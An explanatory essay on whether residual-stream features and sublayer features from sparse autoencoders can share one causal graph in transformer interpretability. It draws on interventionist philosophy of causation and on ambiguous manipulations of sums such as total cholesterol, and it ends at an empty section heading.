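# Residual-stream and sublayer features in one causal graph: distinct variables and double counting

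## What are residual-stream features and sublayer features, and how do they end up in one graph?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, passes the vector through a stack of layers, and then computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the layers compute. They often present their findings as a circuit, a graph whose nodes are parts of the computation and whose arrows show which part acts on which. Some of these graphs have nodes for both a running total and the amounts added to it. A total and its parts may not be separate variables in one causal model, and a researcher who adds up the credit given to each may count some of it more than once.

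### A transformer layer is an addition

The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding, which is the vector that the model first looks up for the token. Each layer has two blocks, or sublayers. The attention block brings in information from other token positions. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Both take the residual stream as input and add an output vector back to it, and nothing else changes the stream. For one layer at one position:

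next residual stream = current residual stream + attention output + MLP output

Each attention and MLP sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all the sublayer outputs so far. After the last layer of a 24-layer model, that is a sum of 49 vectors.

A sublayer's output stays in the residual stream until a later sublayer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) and some MLP neurons remove earlier layers' output this way. So a vector can be large in one sublayer's output but absent from the stream a few layers later.

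A causal graph depends on which of two designs the model's layers use. In a sequential layer, the MLP's input is the current residual stream plus the attention output. In a parallel layer, attention and the MLP both read the current stream, and the model adds their outputs to it at the end, so attention can't affect the MLP in the same layer. Pythia, a family of open models widely used in interpretability research, has parallel layers, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) accordingly notes that attention in a Pythia layer has no effect on that layer's MLP.

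One complication is that most transformers normalise the stream before each sublayer, rescaling it by an amount that depends on the stream itself. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that this makes the step from one sublayer's output to another's input nonlinear. Circuit researchers usually treat the rescaling as part of the sublayer that follows it, which keeps the graph exact. The rescaling does not affect how sublayer outputs are added to the stream.

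### Features and error terms

The single coordinates of these vectors rarely mean anything a person can name. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result for an activation vector x as

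x = f1·v1 + f2·v2 + … + b + e

Each v is a fixed direction of length one, and each f is that direction's activation on this input. Activations are never negative, and most are zero. A feature is one direction together with its activation. The term b is the same for every input. The error term e is the part of x that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, so the equation holds exactly, however bad the SAE is.

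An SAE has many more features than the vector has dimensions. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 64 features per dimension for Pythia-70M, and used existing SAEs with eight per dimension for Google's Gemma-2-2B. SAEs are trained to minimise reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features' total activation. The penalty keeps most features at zero.

Each SAE is trained on activations from one place in the model. A residual-stream feature comes from an SAE trained on the residual stream after some layer, and a sublayer feature comes from one trained on an attention output or an MLP output. These SAEs are trained independently, so two of them may learn nearly the same direction, such as one for plural nouns, or they may split the same information into features differently.

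Residual-stream and sublayer SAEs also differ in how much their errors affect the model's predictions. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues put the error terms at 1 to 15% of the variance, and at a given layer the residual-stream SAEs reconstruct their vectors about as well as the attention and MLP SAEs do. When they replaced an attention output with its reconstruction and dropped the error, Pythia-70M's prediction loss rose by 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the layer. The rise was 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.24 to 0.58 for the residual stream. This is roughly what one would expect, because an attention output is one contribution among many, while the residual stream carries everything the later layers receive. These increases in loss are a good reason to keep error terms in the graph.

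A layer adds whole vectors, and this addition does not hold for individual features. An SAE computes its activations with a threshold, below which a feature stays at zero, so two sublayer outputs that are each too weak to switch on a residual-stream feature may switch it on together. The feature directions learned in one place also need not match those learned in another. The full sum still holds when it includes the SAEs' errors. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports SAEs trained on every part of GPT-2 that adds to the stream (the word embedding, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs), and expresses a residual-stream vector as the sum of all the upstream features and errors. If an SAE on the residual stream also decomposes that vector, the graph contains two complete decompositions of it, in two different sets of directions.

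### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and rules, called structural equations, that each give one variable's value from the values of others. Variables without an equation get their values from outside the model. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a small neural network in this form. The input X comes from outside the network. The first hidden layer H1 is a function of X, the second hidden layer H2 is a function of H1, and the output Y is a function of H2. The network has no internal randomness, so the input and the equations determine the values of H1, H2 and Y.

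An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation but leaving all the others in force. Setting H2 to zero changes Y, because Y's equation now uses zero for H2, but doesn't change H1, because H1's equation doesn't include H2. Asiaee counts several routine laboratory operations as interventions, including setting a neuron to zero and activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an internal value from one run into the other. An intervention that holds a variable at a fixed value is called a clamp.

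Intervening on a single equation is much easier in a neural network than in an economy, where it is rarely possible to override one equation and leave the others in place. An interpretability researcher has every equation of the model and can rerun it with one overridden as often as needed.

The arithmetic is easier to see in a toy model with one sequential layer, one token position, no normalisation, and a single number in place of each vector. The model has no error terms, which amounts to assuming that every SAE reconstructs its input exactly.

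| Variable | Stands for | Structural equation | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | residual stream entering the layer | set from outside | 1 |
| a | attention output | a = 0.5·r0 | 0.5 |
| p | MLP output | p = 0.4·(r0 + a) | 0.6 |
| r1 | residual stream leaving the layer | r1 = r0 + a + p | 2.1 |
| y | output of the model | y = r1 | 2.1 |

Suppose a researcher clamps a at 0. The MLP's input falls from 1.5 to 1, so p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and r1 becomes 1 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.4. The output has dropped by 0.7, which is the total effect of the change in a because everything downstream was allowed to change.

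The direct effect is the change that passes from one node to another without going through any other node of the graph. To find the direct effect of a on r1, the researcher clamps a at 0 and p at its old value of 0.6. r1 then drops by 0.5 to 1.6. The remaining 0.2 of the total effect went through the MLP. In a parallel layer, p would depend on r0 alone, so the total and direct effects of a on r1 would both be 0.5.

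A total effect depends only on the equations and the intervention, but a direct effect also depends on which nodes we include in the graph. In the toy graph, the attention output a has no direct effect on y because its whole effect passes through r1. If we remove r1 from the graph and write y = r0 + a + p, the same attention output has a direct effect of 0.5 on y, even though the model's computation hasn't changed.

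### From circuits of components to circuits of features

A full causal graph of a language model is too big to serve as an explanation. A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for one behaviour, such as choosing "has" or "have" to agree with the subject. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the two usual tests of a circuit. Removing it should ruin the behaviour, and the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour. They remove the circuit by clamping all its components to zero.

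In their coarser graphs, the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, between 234 and 1,188 of them in the models they studied. The residual stream is represented by the edges between these nodes and has no node of its own. Because the stream is a sum, any component can receive what any earlier component added, so an edge can run from a head in layer 2 straight to an MLP in layer 20. Tan and colleagues call this unrolling the stream into a graph of components. Only the parts of the sum appear as nodes, so the question of whether the sum is a variable distinct from its parts doesn't arise.

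*Sparse Feature Circuits* was one of the first methods to search for circuits among SAE features, according to a later forum post, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*. It placed SAEs at every attention output, every MLP output and every residual-stream layer. At each of these locations, Marks and colleagues replace the vector with the sum of its features, the constant and the error term. This leaves the vector's value unchanged, but makes each feature activation and each error a separate quantity that a researcher can set by hand or take a gradient with respect to. The feature activations and errors from all three kinds of location, at particular token positions, become nodes in one graph.

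To pick out a circuit, they score every node using two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They run the model on the first, set the node to the value it takes on the second, and record the change in a chosen measure of the output, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They call this change an indirect effect because it is the part of the input's influence that travels through the node. It is also the node's own total effect on the output, because everything after the node responds. There are too many nodes to run the experiment on each, so they estimate the effects from gradients. The estimate that took the least compute was too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they switched to one that averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. They keep the nodes whose scores pass a threshold, then score the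 arrows between them with a formula meant to leave out influence that runs through other nodes.

The resulting circuits are small. On held-out sentences, about 100 nodes recovered most of Pythia-70M's performance at subject-verb agreement, and about 500 nodes recovered most of Gemma-2-2B's. The test skipped the first third of each circuit, however, because nodes there tend to respond to particular words that the new sentences did not contain. For a case study of agreement across a relative clause ("The girls that the teacher sees have…"), the researchers cut the Pythia circuit down to 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but this smaller circuit recovered only 21% of the performance. It contains both residual-stream features and sublayer features, and one group in the researchers' summary of it includes features from the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of layers 2 and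 3.

A residual-stream feature in such a graph has a structural equation, like every other node. The model adds the incoming stream, the attention output and the MLP output, and the SAE computes the feature's activation from the sum. The feature therefore has incoming arrows from the features and errors of all three. The toy model has no SAE step, so the equation is just r1 = r0 + a + p, and the graph has a node for each of these four variables. If r0 is 1, a is 0.5 and p is 0.6, then r1 must be 2.1, but we usually require that each variable in a causal model can be set separately from the rest.

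## Why must the variables in one causal graph be separately settable?

The requirement comes from interventionism, a theory on which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the everyday idea behind it, that if X causes Y, then manipulating X in the right way should change Y. The philosopher James Woodward explained what "the right way" is in *Making Things Happen* (2003), and most of the later debate starts from his definitions.

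### What counts as an intervention

Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. Woodward introduces a further variable, I, which acts on X. As Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, sets out the definition, I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. At some values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
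3. I affects Y only by way of X.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y whose path to Y doesn't run through X.

An intervention on X occurs when the variable I takes a value that fixes X. The last two conditions prevent confounding. If whatever changed X also affected Y by another route, we could learn nothing about X's effect on Y from a change in Y.

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley, who modelled how the voltage across a neuron's membrane affects the membrane's ion channels and how currents through the channels affect the voltage. To separate the two influences, they used a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage at a level the experimenter chooses. With the clamp on, the voltage depended only on the device, so they could attribute the channels' response to the voltage.

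Woodward then defines causes in terms of interventions. Relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value. For X to be an indirect cause of Y, a chain of direct causes must lead from X to Y, and some intervention on X must change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while only the variables off that chain stay fixed.

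Unlike a direct cause, an intervention is defined without reference to a set of variables. An intervention on X must be independent of Y's other causes, whether or not the graph has nodes for them.

### Independent fixability

To test whether X causes Y with Z held fixed, we have to be able to change X without changing Z. If that's impossible, the claim has no meaning because there is no situation it could describe. The variables in a graph must therefore be separately settable for every arrow, and every missing arrow, to have a definite meaning.

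Woodward calls this condition independent fixability in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011; journal version 2015). A set of variables is independently fixable if and only if, for every combination of values that the variables can take individually, separate interventions could set all the variables to those values at once.

Woodward uses an example from the philosopher David Lewis to illustrate variables that cannot be set separately. One variable records whether a person says hello loudly or does something else, and another records whether the person says hello at all. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so one combination of values is impossible, and the variables are not distinct enough for either to cause the other.

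A combination of values counts as possible here if logic, mathematics and the meanings of the variables allow it, even if causal laws rule it out. In mechanics, for example, a particle's positions and momenta at different times are independently fixable, even though the laws of motion rule out many combinations of them. Woodward also recalls an old argument that a desire to drink beer can't cause beer-drinking because the two are logically connected. But people can want beer without drinking it and drink it without wanting it, so every combination is possible and the desire can be a cause. Woodward acknowledges that the condition relies on a prior understanding of what is possible.

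The philosopher Reutlinger has proposed dropping the demand that interventions be possible. Instead, we would imagine a miracle that sets X and calculate what follows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*). This wouldn't solve the problem for a graph that contains a total and all its parts, because a miracle in Lewis's sense breaks a law of nature, not the rule of arithmetic that makes the total equal the sum of its parts.

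Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, derives a very similar condition from the definition of a direct cause. He argues that variables can share a model only if we can test every pair of them for direct causation. So we must be able to set every proper subset of the variables (any selection that leaves at least one out) to every combination of their values.

Checking variables two at a time would miss the problem with sums. If a total and its two parts can each be any number, positive or negative, we can set any two of them freely, but arithmetic then fixes the third, so we can't set all three independently. A model containing these three variables violates Weslake's condition once it also contains an effect, because the total and both parts are then a proper subset of its variables.

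### Modularity is about equations

Modularity is a different requirement from independent fixability. A model is modular if we can disrupt the equation for any one variable and leave all the other equations working as before. Independent fixability concerns which combinations of values the variables can take.

The voltage clamp illustrates how variables can be independently fixable in a model that is not modular. The device overrides whatever normally sets the voltage, and the experiment is informative only if the channels still respond to voltage as usual. Suppose the clamp also damaged the channels, so that they responded differently. Every combination of voltage and channel conductance would still be possible, so the variables would still be independently fixable. But the model would not be modular, because intervening on the equation for voltage would also change the equation for conductance.

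A model can also have no modularity problems and still fail independent fixability. If both of Lewis's variables get their values from outside the model, neither has an equation to disrupt, but it is still impossible to set one to "says hello loudly" and the other to "doesn't say hello".

A definition written as a structural equation meets neither requirement. If a variable is defined as the sum of others, no intervention can disrupt the equation while the others keep their values, and the combinations of values that such an intervention would produce are impossible.

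### The exclusion argument

Philosophers worked out the consequences of these definitions mainly in a dispute about the mind. Non-reductive physicalists hold that mental properties supervene on physical ones, meaning that mental properties cannot change unless physical ones do. They deny that the two are identical, since different brain processes could realise the same decision. They also hold that mental properties have physical effects. Jaegwon Kim objected to this combination of views, arguing that if a brain process is already sufficient for an action, the decision contributes nothing to causing it.

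Kim's argument needs the premise that actions don't routinely have two sufficient causes at once. Baumgartner showed that Woodward's definitions lead to a similar conclusion without it. His later paper illustrates the argument with a decision, the brain process on which it supervenes, and the action that follows:

1. If the decision causes the action, an intervention on the decision with respect to the action is possible.
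2. Such an intervention must be independent of every cause of the action whose path doesn't run through the decision.
3. The brain process causes the action.
4. Supervenience isn't a causal relation, so the brain process doesn't act on the action by way of the decision.
5. An intervention on the decision must therefore be independent of the brain process.
6. The decision can't change unless the brain process changes, so anything that changes the decision is correlated with the brain process.
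7. No such intervention is possible, and the decision doesn't cause the action.

The steps apply not only to decisions but to any property that depends non-causally on another, is not identical to it, and supposedly shares its effects. Baumgartner himself doesn't accept the conclusion. He thinks scientific investigation, not a priori argument, should settle whether such properties have effects of this kind, and he takes the argument as a reason to give up one of its premises.

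### Woodward's exemption and Baumgartner's answer

Woodward replied that arguments of this kind hold the wrong things fixed, much as Shapiro and Sober had said in 2007. In their view, a test of whether X causes Y should hold fixed the common causes of X and Y, but not the properties on which X supervenes. The decision supervenes on the brain process, so it is impossible to change the decision while holding that process fixed.

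Woodward builds the exemption into his definitions, which *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* (Baumgartner) reconstructs in detail. An intervention on X may now affect Y through X or through any variable related to X by supervenience or definition, and it may be correlated with other causes of Y on such a path. A test for direct causation no longer requires holding fixed the variables related in this way to X or to Y, but ordinary causes and correlates must still be held fixed. Under these rules, a person can intervene on the decision, let the brain process change with it, and count the decision as a cause if the action changes.

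Woodward supports the exemption with examples from ordinary science. A researcher testing a drug can't change the drug's large-scale properties while holding its chemistry fixed, yet no one infers that those properties have no effect on recovery. Similarly, total cholesterol is by definition the sum of two kinds, so a researcher studying whether it affects heart disease would be wrong to try to change it while holding both kinds fixed.

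One of Baumgartner's two main objections is that the exemption leaves two different graphs that no experiment can tell apart. In both, the brain process causes some further event in the nervous system, which causes the action. One graph has an extra arrow from the decision to that further event. Telling them apart would require changing the decision while holding the brain process fixed, which is impossible. Yet under Woodward's amended theory, the graph with the extra arrow is always the correct one.

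According to Baumgartner, the theory assumes what the non-reductive physicalist set out to prove if the arrow is a claim about the world. If the arrow is a convention for drawing graphs, we could just as well choose to draw as few arrows as possible. He says Woodward sees no causal difference between the graphs, because they predict the same result for every possible intervention.

He also objects that the drug and cholesterol examples don't support the exemption for minds. The medical researcher assumes that the drug's large-scale properties are nothing over and above its chemistry, so at most one process leads from the drug to recovery. But many non-reductive physicalists hold that decisions have causal powers of their own. If they are right, two processes may lead to the action, and letting the brain process vary could confound the test.

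This is a good objection to using experiments as evidence that minds have independent powers, but it doesn't undermine the exemption where one variable reduces to others. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) continue the wider dispute in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, where they develop what they consider the strongest interventionist exclusion argument so far and propose a way to overcome it.

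### Can one graph contain both variables?

Another response is to keep the requirement and restrict which variables may go in the graph. Eronen, Yang and Hoffmann-Kolss all consider a model defective if its variables violate independent fixability.

Eronen argues from the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption of causal modelling that each variable, given its direct causes, is statistically independent of every variable it doesn't affect. In a graph with the decision, the brain process and the action, the decision and the brain process have no causes and neither affects the other. The condition therefore implies that they are independent, but they are correlated. Baumgartner notes that the Markov condition constrains only sets of variables that include every relevant common cause, so he prefers independent fixability, which constrains every set.

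Shapiro and Sober come close to this position but don't state a rule about graphs. Baumgartner suggests that they implicitly treat separate settability as a precondition for applying Woodward's theory. With that precondition, the theory doesn't settle whether the decision causes the action. Woodward wrote in 2008 that causal claims are ill-defined when the interventions they involve are impossible on logical or conceptual grounds, but most non-reductive physicalists think such claims are meaningful and often true.

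Eronen proposes deleting the brain process from the graph and keeping the decision and the action. Baumgartner points out that this doesn't work by itself, because the original definition requires an intervention to be independent of all the action's other causes, including those with no node in the graph. If we relax the definition to consider only causes that have nodes, it no longer rules out ordinary confounding. If some factor outside the graph influences both Y and the variable we use to change X, then X and Y will vary together, and X will wrongly count as a cause of Y under the relaxed definition.

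Weslake's more careful amendment requires an intervention on X with respect to Y to satisfy the independence conditions in every legitimate model that contains the intervention variable, X and Y. An ordinary confounder will appear in some such model, so the test still detects it. The brain process never appears in such a model, because Weslake's settability condition forbids any model from containing both the decision and a variable that necessitates it. The decision and the brain process can then each be a cause, but in different models.

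Woodward and Weslake both let the dependent variable be a cause. Woodward's amended definitions apply even when one graph contains both that variable and the one it depends on, whereas Weslake requires separate models for them. Weslake's condition is therefore as strict about a single graph as Eronen's.

Weslake also gives a more general argument for the exemption. For any variable, we can define others that are logically or conceptually tied to it. If a test of the original variable had to hold all of these fixed, no variable could pass, and there would be no causes. The argument applies directly to sums. Suppose X affects Y, and we define S as the sum of X and an unrelated quantity Z. X can't change while S and Z both stay fixed, but defining S can't have stopped X from affecting Y.

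### Supervenience, parts and sums

The debate tends to treat several non-causal relations alike. In his later paper, Baumgartner explicitly uses supervenience and definitional dependence to stand for a family of relations that includes constitution and the part-whole relation. Differences among these relations affect which arguments apply to a total and the amounts added to it.

The decision supervenes on the brain process, so the brain process fixes the decision. The reverse doesn't hold, because many brain processes could realise the same decision. On the non-reductive view, the decision is also something beyond the brain process and may have powers of its own.

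Woodward argues that part–whole relations between things settle very little about causation, because only variables can be causes, and variables describing a whole may be distinct from variables describing its parts. Ion channels are parts of a cell membrane, but the voltage across the membrane isn't made up of the channels' conductances, and experimenters can set it separately from them. The voltage can therefore affect the conductances. Woodward's 2011 statement of independent fixability listed part–whole relations among those that limit what is possible, but the restatement in *Downward Causation and Levels* omits them. Whether two vectors can share a causal graph thus depends on which combinations of their values are possible, not on whether one is called part of the other.

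When one variable is defined as the sum of others, it is nothing more than that sum, and the relation is an equation between the variables. We can calculate any one of them from the rest, so the dependence runs in every direction.

Much of the exclusion argument carries over to sums. A total can't change unless at least one part changes, so under Woodward's original definition no intervention on the total is independent of its parts. If the parts cause some effect, the total can't be a cause of it. A part also can't change while the total and the other parts all stay fixed, so if we instead assume that the total is a cause, the same argument implies that the parts are not. Since we could start from either assumption, the sensible conclusion is that the original definition requires the wrong things to be held fixed.

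The strongest objection to Woodward's exemption doesn't apply to sums. Baumgartner's worry about a second causal route depends on the dependent variable having causal powers of its own, and he agrees that a sum has none. In his view, "total cholesterol causes heart disease" and "its two components cause heart disease" describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail, so the components can't confound a test of the total. His point that no experiment can distinguish certain graphs still holds, but with sums there is no hidden fact that would make one graph right and another wrong. If we draw arrows from both the total and its parts, the arrow from the total redescribes influence that the other arrows already represent, and the exemption doesn't allow us to add their strengths together.

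Leaving out one of the parts may not make a graph safe. Weslake discusses a case with the same structure, in which a mental property depends on a brain process and on something else, such as the thinker's surroundings. The brain process causes the action, and the surroundings make no difference to the action. Because neither fixes the mental property alone, a model can contain the mental property together with either one of them.

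If the model includes the brain process, changing the mental property while holding the brain process fixed means changing the surroundings, and the action stays the same. If the model includes the surroundings instead, changing the mental property while holding them fixed means changing the brain process, and the action may change. The mental property is therefore a cause in the second model but not in the first. Weslake thinks that the interventionist's reliance on such models exposes a limitation of the theory.

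A total and all but one of its parts are separately settable if the parts can be positive or negative. But changing the total while holding those parts fixed changes the remaining part, which has no node in the graph, so the test measures that part's effect.

The exemption also doesn't specify which parts should change when someone changes the total. Woodward therefore adds a requirement of realisation-independence, meaning that all, or almost all, ways of producing a given value of X must have the same effect on Y. The temperature of a gas meets this requirement because the many arrangements of molecules that give one temperature have practically the same effect on variables such as pressure. A total fails the requirement if its parts have different effects, because the outcome then depends on which part the experimenter changes.

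## What goes wrong when one variable is the sum of others?

Total cholesterol is the standard example of a total whose parts have different effects. In the simplest version, it is the sum of low-density lipoprotein cholesterol (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein cholesterol (HDL), which protects against it. A drug that raises the total can therefore harm or help the heart, depending on which part it raises. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call an intervention, or "manipulation", ambiguous if it sets a variable's value but leaves the values of the underlying causes open.

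### Many ways to raise a total

In their hypothetical story, researchers conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol. The diets lower the two kinds in different proportions, so experiments with the diets give very different results. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues present a similar story as history in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Some experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others that it reduced it.

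A few invented numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose a person has 3 units of LDL and 1 unit of HDL, and that

risk score = 2·LDL − HDL

The total is 4 and the risk score is 5. A researcher now sets the total to 5.

| How the total goes from 4 to 5 | LDL | HDL | Risk score | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | +2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Raise each by 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
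| Raise LDL by 2 and lower HDL by 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 | +5 |

All four rows set the total to 5, so "the effect of setting the total to 5" has no single value. The score can even change while the total stays the same. If one unit of LDL replaces the unit of HDL, the total is still 4 but the score rises to 8.

A little algebra isolates the ambiguous part. The change in HDL is the change in the total minus the change in LDL, so

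change in score = 3·(change in LDL) − (change in total)

The 3 is the difference between the two effects per unit, 2 and −1. If the effects were equal, this term would be zero, and the change in the total would be enough to predict the change in the score. The manipulation is ambiguous whenever the effects differ, even if they have the same sign. With effects of 2 and 1, for example, the score would rise whichever part the researcher raised, but the size of the rise would depend on which part it was.

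Spirtes and Scheines use a version with probabilities. Each kind of cholesterol is Low or High, and the total is Medium if exactly one of them is High. The probability of heart disease is 80% if only LDL is High and 10% if only HDL is High, so the result of setting the total to Medium depends on which one is High. From their other figures we can calculate that about 48% of the whole population has heart disease, so setting the total to Medium could greatly raise or lower the rate. Among people whose total happens to be Medium, the rate is about 61%, because most of them have High LDL. That rate reflects how people in this population come to have a Medium total, so we can't use it to predict the result of setting the total in either way.

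Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways a researcher could report the effect of setting the total to Medium. The researcher could give the whole range of possible effects, put probabilities on the underlying combinations, or admit that the information isn't sufficient. Reporting one of the possible figures as if it were the only one would be misleading, but they point out that a randomised trial produces this kind of answer. A trial of a drug that raises LDL gives a correct result for that drug, but its data give no sign that another drug with the same effect on the total might have the opposite effect on the heart.

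Ambiguity can also cause errors in algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. Spirtes and Scheines add two more diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. The diseases are statistically independent, but each is correlated with total cholesterol. If the total affected the first disease, whatever links the total to the second disease would also link the two diseases. A standard algorithm therefore returns "none" for the effect of changing the total on either disease. But a drug that raises the total by raising HDL from Low to High increases the probability of the first disease from 0.2 to 0.9. Once the algorithm allows for ambiguous manipulations, it returns "can't tell" instead.

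Including the total and only one of its parts in a graph is still a problem, because a test of the total then measures the effect of the missing part. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, defines a manipulation of some variables as an action that sets them and does nothing to the other variables in the model. Whether an action manipulates a variable therefore depends on what else the model includes. For example, raising LDL by 1 and leaving HDL alone manipulates only the total in a model with the total and HDL, but manipulates both variables in a model with the total and LDL.

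The invented risk score can be rewritten to suit either model:

- With the total and HDL as variables, risk score = 2·total − 3·HDL.
- With the total and LDL as variables, risk score = 3·LDL − total.

Raising the total by one unit increases the risk by 2 in the first model and reduces it by 1 in the second. Both equations are correct, but the total's coefficient is the effect of LDL in the first and the effect of HDL in the second. To interpret "the effect of the total" in a graph, a reader needs to know which part the graph leaves out.

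### When does a model of totals agree with a model of parts?

Instead of asking what the effect of the total is, Rubenstein and colleagues ask when a coarse model and a detailed model count as descriptions of the same system. They start with a rule that turns detailed values into coarse ones, such as adding LDL and HDL and keeping the risk score. Each model also comes with a list of the interventions it allows. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if we can assign a coarse intervention to every detailed intervention in a way that meets three conditions:

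1. The two interventions lead to the same probabilities for the coarse variables.
2. Every coarse intervention corresponds to at least one detailed intervention.
3. If a researcher can perform one detailed intervention on top of another, without undoing it, the same is true of the coarse interventions assigned to them.

The cholesterol model fails the first condition. "Set LDL to 4 and HDL to 1" and "set LDL to 3 and HDL to 2" both fix the total at 5, so both should correspond to "set the total to 5". The coarse model makes only one prediction for that intervention, but the two detailed interventions give risk scores of 7 and 4. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations in general arise from inexact transformations like this one.

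Whether the coarse model is exact depends on which interventions are allowed. If everyone had 1 unit of HDL and no intervention could change it, the coarse equation would be risk score = 2·total − 3, and it would be correct for every intervention on LDL. Allowing a drug that raises HDL would make the coarse model wrong, even though cholesterol would still affect the heart in the same way.

They also prove a positive result for linear systems. Suppose several causes each affect several outcomes, and we replace all the causes with their average and all the outcomes with theirs. The coarse model is exact if each cause's effects on the outcomes add up to the same number. The proof covers interventions that set all the causes together, all the outcomes together, or both.

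With a single outcome, the condition requires every cause to have the same effect per unit, which matches the algebra for the risk score. With several outcomes, it is less strict. In another invented example, one cause adds 3 per unit to the first outcome and nothing to the second, while another adds 1 per unit to the first and 2 to the second. Both causes add 3 per unit to the sum of the outcomes, so setting the total of the causes has a definite effect on that sum. The effect of setting the total on the first outcome alone is still ambiguous, because it depends on which cause changes.

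### Constraints and the disconnect operation

An exact transformation keeps the total and its parts in separate models, but sometimes we want them in one. For example, LDL is hard to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from total cholesterol, HDL and triglycerides, another fat in the blood. A standard causal model can't include all these variables, because it requires that a researcher can set them to any combination of values at once, and a total and its parts can't be set independently. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of setting LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. This is impossible if the total is the sum of LDL and HDL, because it would have to be 190.

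They solve this by giving the model a list of permitted states alongside its structural equations. A constraint such as total = LDL + HDL excludes every state in which the sum is wrong. Unlike an equation, a constraint holds under every intervention. It can also determine the value of a variable that has no equation. To predict the result of an intervention, we override the equations for the variables we set and look for permitted states that satisfy the remaining equations. There may be one such state, several, or none.

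They illustrate the consequences with temperature. One variable records the temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, with the constraint F = 1.8·C + 32. Of the two, only Celsius has an equation, which takes its value from outside the model. A vulnerable patient suffers heatstroke if the Celsius temperature is at least 40. At the start it is 35 °C (95 °F), and the patient is well.

Setting Celsius to 40 makes Fahrenheit 104 through the constraint, and the patient suffers heatstroke, as expected. Setting Fahrenheit to 104 has no solution, even though it should be equivalent, because the equation for Celsius still gives 35 while the constraint requires 40. Under the usual logical convention, any statement about what follows from an impossible setting is trivially true, including that the patient stays well.

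To repair this, Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation, so that only the constraints limit its value. If we disconnect Celsius and set Fahrenheit to 104, the only solution has Celsius at 40 and the patient suffering heatstroke. The original difference between the two scales comes entirely from the choice to attach the equation to Celsius, not from anything about heat.

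Temperature is an easy case because the reading on one scale determines the reading on the other. In the paper's cholesterol model, the total consists of HDL, LDL and very-low-density lipoprotein cholesterol (VLDL), which does its harm mainly by raising triglycerides. Each part has its own equation, with diet as the input, and the parts and triglycerides together determine how much plaque builds up in the arteries. The total has no equation, only the constraint that it equals the sum of the three parts.

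A researcher can set any of the parts in this model, and the total adjusts. If the researcher sets the total to a new value while all three parts still follow their equations, the model has no solution. If the researcher removes LDL's equation and sets the total higher, LDL makes up the whole difference and plaque increases. Removing HDL's equation instead makes HDL rise and plaque decrease. Removing all three equations leaves infinitely many solutions, since the parts can take any levels that add up to the new total. This is an ambiguous manipulation in Spirtes and Scheines's sense.

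The disconnect operation requires the researcher to say which parts may change, although it doesn't remove the ambiguity. Woodward's exemption lets the parts vary when someone intervenes on the total, but separately requires that it not matter how they vary. The disconnect operation can also give a definite answer when it does matter, provided that the researcher states the method.

Beckers and colleagues' last example shows how much the method can matter even when no variable is a sum of others. We can describe a point on a plane by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, or by its distance and direction from the origin. Suppose a point is 3 across and 4 up, at distance 5, and we want to move it to 4 across. Sliding it sideways leaves it 4 up. Moving it outwards in the same direction puts it about 5.3 up. Rotating it around the origin at the same distance puts it 3 up. Each method corresponds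 to disconnecting a different pair of variables.

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) also distinguishes two ways to intervene on an aggregate. One is to fix each component separately, which cuts it off from its normal causes. The other is to fix only the total and let the components respond to those causes as far as the total allows. In the cholesterol case, the two differ in whether a person's diet still affects LDL and HDL while a drug holds the total steady. The paper concludes that an intervention on an aggregate needs an explicit probability distribution for how the components change with it.

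### When the total is fixed and the parts vary

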